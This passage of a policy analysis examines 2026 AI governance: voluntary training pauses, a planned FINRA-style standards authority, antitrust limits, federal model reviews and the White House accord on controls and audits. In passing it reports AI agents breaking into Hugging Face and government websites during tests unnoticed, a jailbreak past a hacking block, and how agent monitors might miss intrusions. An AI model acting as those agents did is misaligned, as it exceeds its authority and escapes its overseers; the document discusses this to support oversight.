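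OpenAI's statement is closer to the second picture. The company complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, so its problem is more a lack of confidence in others than a temptation to race alone. President Trump, who reportedly said that "whoever wins AI wins", appears to value the prize for racing alone at far more than 4. If it were worth 10, pF would have to exceed 7.

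### The separate pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement.

| Developer | Announced | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | 31 August | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
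| OpenAI | By 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic | 30 November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* give the dates and scope of the August measures, and the Associated Press reported OpenAI's condition for resuming in September. The two companies' August measures overlapped, but each company had recently discovered break-ins by its own agents, so the overlap is poor evidence that one was following the other. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. No other large developer is known to have stopped training in response.

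Unlike the earlier measures, Anthropic's November delay in pretraining a new model was not triggered by an incident. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Anthropic wants to protect the new model better against theft and improve its alignment before starting, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it can detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

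*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". He says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic could thus lose between a ninth and a quarter of an American lead over China. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but OpenAI announced no delay of its own in its statement that day. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though release dates are weak evidence of how fast a company's research is moving.

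The delay also looks smaller beside Anthropic's recent acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported on 6 November that METR had reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer that works twice as fast and loses six weeks still does in one year what used to take about 21 months. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings but said that the company had redacted a lot, partly to avoid giving others a guide to going faster. The redactions make the estimate harder to check.

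Both companies paused only part of their work, mostly after incidents that had made it riskier to continue. Neither would have paused if racing were always the better choice. For a few weeks after an accident, the reward for racing alone may well be closer to 2.5 than to 4.

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways to link such decisions, some stronger than others. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance on conditions for pausing, submit to a single auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests, or pause because the law requires it. The pauses of 2026 were purely voluntary. With a single auditor, Anthropic and Google would also have had to pause if an OpenAI model had failed its tests. Amodei means something close to this when he urges every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

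### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He noted that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. On this view, each company can hold back a product when it finds a problem, without coordinating with others. That works for faults that a company finds before release and that matter only once customers have the model. Delaying a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

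Trump objects that the United States would give up its lead. He rejected the slowdown soon after Amodei's September essay, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Amodei argues more substantially that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to hold China back. He supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. How strong his argument is depends on how long the slowdown lasts. One 90-day wait would not use up a lead of 6 to 12 months, but several in a row could if Chinese developers did not wait as well.

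Because of those same export controls, Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. The accusation of exclusion is unfair, since Amodei's third step is to negotiate with China. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States kept its advantage in chips, and his essays offer Beijing little in return beyond a lower risk of catastrophe.

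Other critics see self-interest in these calls. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race encourages recklessness but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower one. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's report that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow would let today's leaders shut out newcomers, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could switch off a model.

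Amodei himself wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and his proposed rules apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This answers Karpf better than it answers Le Pogam, because the rules would start to apply to a start-up just as it began to threaten the leading companies. A rule can also benefit those companies and still be worth having. Anthropic's motive is a good reason to let someone else write the details, but it doesn't affect whether a 60-day wait would make AI safer.

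Other opponents want to go much further. Greg Casar, one of the members of Congress who questioned OpenAI about its agents, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He cites the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits, and his belief that developers can make it safe. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief. According to Zvi, Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice in time that it should stop. Zvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it.

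## The plan for an industry standards authority

If developers are to pace one another, someone has to write the tests that all of them use. Since the summer of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a private body to write them. They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that polices American stockbrokers at the brokers' expense. A self-regulatory organisation is run or funded by an industry, and writes and applies rules for its members.

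### Hassabis's proposal

AI executives pitched common standards at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a detailed design for an American standards body for frontier AI. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

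The body would first decide which models to examine. Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* quotes the essay's definition of a "Frontier-class" model as one that passes thresholds on benchmarks the body chooses and regularly updates. The developer would then submit the model up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) lists hacking, biology and deception among the test topics. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests that affect national security.

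Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports. Developers would also work with the body to fix critical weaknesses found after release. Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year.

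The industry would provide most of the money, since large-scale testing needs expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. Independent members would hold a majority on the board. Hassabis wants it to include winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and, according to SiliconANGLE, representatives of open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

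Deception is the closest of the three subjects to alignment, if the tests measure whether a model tends to deceive people and not only whether it can. Timing is a bigger limitation, because a review tied to release would have missed the internal research model that OpenAI blames for most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

### From a federal body to a private one

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would also have overseen the new body.

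A stock-market regulator is an unusual supervisor for AI, but it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations (Fortune, 2026). Giving the job to any other agency would probably have required a new law. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

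Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed the joint work and credited the idea to Hassabis. On 24 September, The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They have provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and have considered several well-known people to run it.

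Stan lists three functions for the authority: setting standards for pre-release tests, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. These correspond to three of the six parts of a common playbook. The list omits thresholds for misaligned behaviour and required responses when a model exceeds them. The companies have not said how the authority would enforce anything.

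They have also not settled whether the authority would test models itself. To do so, it would need its own staff, computing power and access to unreleased models, which developers guard closely. Using certified auditors would be quicker to set up, but the authority would then depend on their reports. It is also unclear which developers would have to join. The founding group does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese company.

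On the available evidence, the authority is still a plan. Reports in early October that it had launched remain unconfirmed, and later events make them doubtful. At the end of November, OpenAI's founders were still asking for shared safety standards, according to El Balad's *"أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, found "no real enforcement" of any kind in early December.

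Because of the delay, six companies, including these three, will probably choose their auditors before the authority can certify any. Under the White House accord of September, they have pledged to hire an outside auditor by the end of December, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

### What makes FINRA work

Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes.

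FINRA can do this because securities law supports it. A firm that trades securities for the American public must normally join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. If a customer accuses a broker of making needless trades in her account to earn commissions, FINRA can demand the broker's records and testimony, and bar him from the industry if he refuses. If a hearing panel finds he broke the rules, it can fine, suspend or bar him. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also approves most of FINRA's rules and can discipline FINRA itself.

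| | FINRA | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that trade for the public | Undecided, and no law requires it |
| Rules | Binding, and mostly subject to SEC approval | Standards that no public body has to approve |
| Access to records | Can demand them from any member | Whatever members agree to provide |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Unspecified |
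| After expulsion | The firm can no longer trade for the public | The developer can still sell its models |
| Appeals | The SEC, then the courts | None announced |

The last three rows matter most. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar point about bank supervisors, who are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. A developer that left the authority would lose a seal of approval and perhaps some customers.

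The authority would also differ from FINRA in its funding. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms and can survive the loss of any one of them. If three companies paid for the authority in equal shares, one that disliked a finding could remove a third of the budget by leaving, and an independent board would find that threat hard to ignore.

Still, people outside the organisation that wrote a private standard can give it force. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) points out that insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that fail an approved standard, and that the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, helps local governments write their building codes. American states could likewise write the authority's tests into law, and companies that buy AI systems could ask for a certificate. None of this requires the federal government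 to act first, but the standards must be good enough for others to rely on.

Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering that he was running the largest Ponzi scheme in history.

### Amodei's agency and Altman's forum

The heads of the three companies started with different designs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a public agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft. Coin Insider reports that his plan would apply to models trained with computing power above a certain amount. Outside auditors would have to examine these models for the dangers of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, or withdraw it after release.

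Altman proposed an international forum. OpenAI then called in September for international technical standards under American leadership, according to Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that all three men want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, and would regulate only the most powerful models.

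The proposals differ over who makes the final decision on releasing a model. Suppose testers find that a new model hides its mistakes, but its developer thinks the problem is minor and wants to release the model anyway. From its first day of operation, Amodei's agency could block the release. Hassabis's body could only advise against it until the tests became compulsory. A forum could give governments a common view of the risk, but each would presumably have to act under its own laws.

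Amodei's design would take longer to set up, because Congress would have to create the agency. A private authority can begin as soon as its members agree, and an agency could later adopt test methods the authority had already tried. Anthropic's part in the plan is therefore consistent with Amodei's view that self-regulation is not a complete solution. However, a working private body could give Congress a reason not to act.

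Licensing also depends on industry more than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work, and investigators criticised its supervision of Boeing after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would face a worse version of this problem, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

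None of the designs offers much to developers outside the United States. ITPro observes that Hassabis gives them only one reason to submit to American tests, which is access to the American market. That may be enough for Mistral, but a Chinese developer with few American customers would lose little by skipping the tests. China has instead called for a global AI organisation open to every country.

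### What rivals may agree on

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are most hostile to "naked" restraints, which do nothing except limit competition. Hovenkamp counts private agreements to slow innovation as naked restraints. He argues that companies competing for profit will choose the pace that earns them the most, which is unlikely to be the best pace for everyone else. He allows that a serious enough threat might persuade the courts otherwise.

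One case he cites is uncomfortably similar to the present one. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies had agreed to share their anti-pollution technology, and the government alleged that they used the agreement to make sure none of them moved ahead of the others. They settled and accepted restrictions on such cooperation. AI developers would be slowing down to make their products safer, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed a benefit to the public. But a court would have to take the developers' word for much of that, and they too would save money by competing less.

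Setting standards is much safer. Hovenkamp counts about 600 private standard-setting organisations in the United States, and the Supreme Court first approved standard-setting by competitors in 1925. Courts now apply the "rule of reason", under which a challenger must show that the organisation has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. In the leading case, a company sued the National Sanitation Foundation for rejecting its commercial refrigerator design. The company lost because it could not show that the foundation had discriminated against it or been plainly anticompetitive.

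Standard-setters do lose when members abuse the process. The National Fire Protection Association once rejected plastic pipes for electrical wiring because makers of steel pipes had told their members to vote against plastic regardless of its merits. In another case, a company's competitors submitted false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove its valve.

These precedents suggest a rough order of risk for AI developers:

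| Agreement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same test methods and incident forms | Low | Each company still decides what to build and when to sell it |
| Share warnings about attacks and failures | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans | The information helps with security rather than with dividing the market |
| Not deploy a model that fails an objective safety test | Moderate | Courts usually accept this if the test is reasonable and applies equally to everyone |
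| Refuse to certify a rival's model without good technical grounds | High | This is what the steel-pipe makers did |
| Train more slowly, or stop training for a fixed period | Highest | The agreement directly limits competition to innovate |

The third row gives developers a fairly safe way to get some of the effect of a slowdown. If every model had to pass a demanding alignment test before deployment, releases would slow, but each model's delay would depend on the evidence about it. Developers could not limit training this way, and training is where Amodei sees much of the danger.

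Developers could reduce the risk by obtaining an antitrust exemption. Mills reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, opposes an exemption. OpenAI says it does not need one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

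Whether the authority needs a waiver depends on what it does. For the three functions in the current plan, OpenAI is probably right, and a broad waiver would mainly protect conduct that deserves scrutiny. A body that coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis suggested, would face much more antitrust risk. Federal supervision would also have helped with this. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed brokers to keep fixed commissions, which would otherwise have been illegal price-fixing, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. By dropping the government from their plan, the companies also gave up their best chance of this protection. Legislation is the surest solution, because developers that each obey a 60-day wait imposed by Congress have not made an agreement with one another.

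### Who gains from common standards

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects that the dominant companies would decide the rules and who may help write them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Consistent with this position, Cohere joined OpenAI and Anthropic in November in signing an international declaration that commits them to common technical standards, while Google and Meta did not sign, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports.

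Hassabis would exempt non-frontier models from start-ups and universities, and give independent members control of the board. This would address much of Gomez's complaint if the three companies keep both features now that the body has no public supervisor. They would do well to invite a company like Cohere before they write the first standard.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, shares Le Pogam's worry that costly rules would shut out start-ups, and calls the law that Amodei wants "regulatory capture". The same cost argument applies to the authority. Sacks says Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. If Sacks is right about the figure, the law would cover models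 well below the frontier. Hassabis's benchmarks could avoid this because the authority could raise them as the best models improve, whereas a fixed computing threshold covers more companies every year as computing power gets cheaper.

### Open models

Open-weight models are a harder case. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. A developer can submit such a model for testing before release like any other, but cannot repair or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A standard that required developers to monitor every user, or to be able to shut a model down, would in effect ban open models at the frontier. It would also suit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed.

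Sacks adds that a business that adapts an open model that exceeds the computing threshold would presumably have to meet the same requirements as the company that trained it. This would be a heavy burden for a firm that only wants to teach a model its product catalogue.

Safety advocates reply that open models pose particular risks, because users can customise them until few safeguards remain. This matters for alignment as well as misuse, since further training can change how a model behaves and a certificate would describe only the version tested. Stricter tests for open models may therefore be justified, such as testing how easily someone can remove the safeguards. Seats for open-source representatives on the board, as Hassabis proposed, would make it harder to turn a reasonable extra test into a ban. A good standard would also specify the result a developer must achieve, but not the method.

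### Standards before the science is ready

The authority could also set a standard too early. If it set a pass mark while alignment tests are still unreliable, developers might train their models to pass a poor test, and a certificate could falsely reassure customers.

Hassabis would deal with this by keeping the tests voluntary until they were shown to work and by updating them regularly. That is sensible, but it leaves open who decides that a test is "effective and robust". Developers that fund the body might want to delay making a difficult test compulsory. An independent board should decide, and it could do so separately for each subject, since tests of hacking ability may well be ready years before tests of deception.

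The objection is also much weaker against the rest of the plan. Developers can report incidents, such as an agent entering another company's systems, before anyone has solved the problem of testing for misalignment. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it claims and whether staff followed up on the alarms. The authority could begin with these duties and publish the results of alignment tests without a pass mark, so that researchers could learn which tests predict how models behave in real use.

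## The White House accord and federal review of new models

The developers dropped government supervision from their plan for a standards authority, but by then the federal government was already reviewing frontier models in other ways. On 5 May 2026, the Trump administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, access to new models before release. *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), a briefing by the accounting firm EY, describes these agreements as voluntary. Within two months, the government had also set up a second voluntary review, forced two Anthropic models offline worldwide, and approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model.

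### The June order

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI at a ceremony with industry executives on 21 May. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a version without ceremony on 2 June. The final text gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

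The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, let the government examine it before they release it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

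None of this binds developers, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. EY notes that a compulsory system would probably need an act of Congress. The review also covers only hacking, so a model that deceived its users but hacked poorly would not qualify. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but it stops outsiders from checking why one model qualified and another did not. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order overall but feared that so much discretion would let the government "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

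### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the government did act against Anthropic, though under a different law. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model that it had blocked from hacking tasks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way around the block and that Amazon's chief executive told officials. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

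The letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all of the industry's new releases. The facts are also disputed. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that at least one security researcher who saw the Amazon work considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak.

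Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these powers to control access by every foreigner in the world.

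Using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, an answer crosses the border but the model's trained parameters stay in the data centre. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated similar remote use of software as outside its export controls. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department the power that Lutnick appeared to assume it already had.

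The government's best reply is probably that foreign rivals could copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer the source code from it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

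The government had shown that it could take a frontier model off the market in a day. But it had published no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed, so other developers could not tell which jailbreak would lead it to remove one of their models. Hoefer worries that such decisions add up to something like a rule without the public comment that normally comes first. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

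### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Around 20 companies got access on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

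This restriction's only legal basis was OpenAI's consent. Fortune (2026) reports that the company called the step voluntary but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI still had good reason to agree, because the government had just shut down its main rival's best models.

| Review | Legal basis | Could the developer refuse? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, from 5 May | Voluntary agreements | Yes | Testing before release |
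| Executive order, 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies | Yes | Hacking ability |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | Export-control law, on a disputed reading | Only by risking civil and criminal penalties | A way around safeguards against hacking |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | A White House request | Yes, in law | The model's security before wider release |

On 4 August, three days after the deadline in the June order, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about federal rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the result stayed confidential, which displeased smaller developers. A rulebook can't serve as a common standard for companies that haven't seen it, though keeping it private may suit a classified hacking test.

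### What the companies signed in September

Misalignment entered federal policy on 29 September, when Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The June order, the export control and the request to OpenAI had not cited it as a reason. The executives were Anthropic's Amodei, Meta's Zuckerberg, xAI's Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord's title reflects an order Trump issued the same day, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the order defines the new term exactly as the law defines the old one.

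The accord is about a page long and commits each company to four "layers" of control. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for the layers, according to CNA (2026).

| Undertaking | What the accord leaves open | Date agreed in December |
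|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | What counts as misaligned, and how much is too much | A roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Whether the team can stop a test or a release | Team formed by 31 December |
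| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Who qualifies, what methods they use and whether they publish | Auditor hired by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that problems get fixed | What the committee must do about a serious finding | First review of compliance by 31 January, which companies "will aim" to hold |

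The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense.

Unlike the June order, the accord covers training as well as release, so its controls should apply to internal tests like the one that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the accord's wording about unintended access to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

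The audit may be narrow, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer designs its monitor to read one in every hundred agent runs. If the monitor does that reliably, the auditor can give it a clean report, even if an agent breaks into a government website in one of the other 99. An auditor could also criticise the design, but the accord does not require it.

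Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists more omissions. No federal agency supervises compliance, and there are no penalties or official certificates. Companies do not have to publish their audits, and no public authority receives them. Görgen reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised "consequences" for companies that break the accord but did not specify any. Of the six parts of a common playbook, the accord supplies a version of outside verification. It leaves the tests, thresholds and required responses to each company, and it does not require companies to report incidents to anyone outside the company.

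The December dates make the promises easier to check, since by New Year anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But no date has been reported for completing an audit. On alignment, the companies have promised only a plan by 31 December. Sputnik quotes the White House as saying the plan will cover technical controls in "critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity", so a company could concentrate on those two areas and say little about others, such as models that falsify research.

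Some companies may already have their auditor. Anthropic could name Accenture, and OpenAI could name Apollo Research or one of its other new evaluators. The accord has no conflict-of-interest rule that would exclude Accenture for its joint business with Anthropic, and no minimum duration that would make Apollo's four months too short.

### How six standards could become one

By the end of January 2027 each company should have minimum standards for its own controls. Two companies might both test their monitors by staging break-ins by AI agents. If the first requires its monitor to catch 95 per cent of them and it catches 90, the company fails its own standard. If the second requires 80 per cent and its monitor catches 85, it passes, although its monitor is worse if the staged break-ins are equally hard. If one company stages cruder break-ins than the other, even the percentages are hardly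 comparable.

The companies could fix much of this themselves at the regular meetings they have promised to hold. They would need to agree on one set of staged break-ins, a scoring method and a minimum score. Sharing test methods carries little antitrust risk, and the planned standards authority could keep the set up to date.

Auditors could also make the standards more alike by using the same procedures for every client and publishing the results in the same form. Financial audits are comparable partly because American public companies follow the same accounting rules. But shared rules did not make auditors independent. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. The accord adopts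 the idea of an outside audit but includes neither inspections of auditors nor limits on their other work.

The federal government could add pressure as a customer. In EY's view, compulsory review would need a new law, except in procurement. Agencies could buy models only from developers that pass a published alignment test. CAISI would be an obvious candidate to write the test because it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Small developers that never sell to the government would be unaffected, but the six signatories would have a strong reason to comply.

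The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against monopolies and against companies that deceive their customers. On 30 September, one day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. If a company publicly claimed to have controls that it lacked, the FTC might be able to treat the claim as deceptive, much as it has done with companies that broke their own privacy policies. That would give voluntary promises some legal weight, but it would also reward vague promises, because they are harder to prove false.

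### The argument over self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports Trump's main argument that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. If someone uses a model to cause harm, he expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with it. The administration also believes that heavier oversight would slow American companies and help China. When the White House announced the June order, it warned that government oversight of every new model would chill free speech and innovation.

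The argument from complexity has some force, because rules that prescribe a particular safeguard could be obsolete within months, while a duty to have working controls would probably last longer. Zuckerberg also presented the accord as a start. But complexity is a better argument against detailed rules than against outside inspection, which the accord itself requires. OpenAI made nearly the opposite case in June in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which says the government has capabilities that "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in hacking and weapons.

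Relying on law enforcement works against criminals who use AI as a tool, and the June order tells prosecutors to give such cases priority. Law enforcement is less suited to misalignment, because the main federal law against hacking punishes intentional access, and in the cases at OpenAI no employee intended the agents to break in. A legal group has brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under a California computer-crime law, and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A win would make it more expensive for developers to neglect self-policing, but they would be held liable only after the damage had occurred.

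Görgen objects that the companies now trusted to police themselves had failed to contain their own agents. He cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers reportedly told them that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. According to those employees, Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, was responsible for day-to-day security decisions.

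If that account is right, it reflects badly on OpenAI, but it also supports the accord's fourth layer, because staff had seen the problem and a board committee that heard directly from them might have overruled the schedule. Another case points to the value of outside researchers, since an internal team can report only what it detects. OpenAI's agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC, and OpenAI did not notice until researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions.

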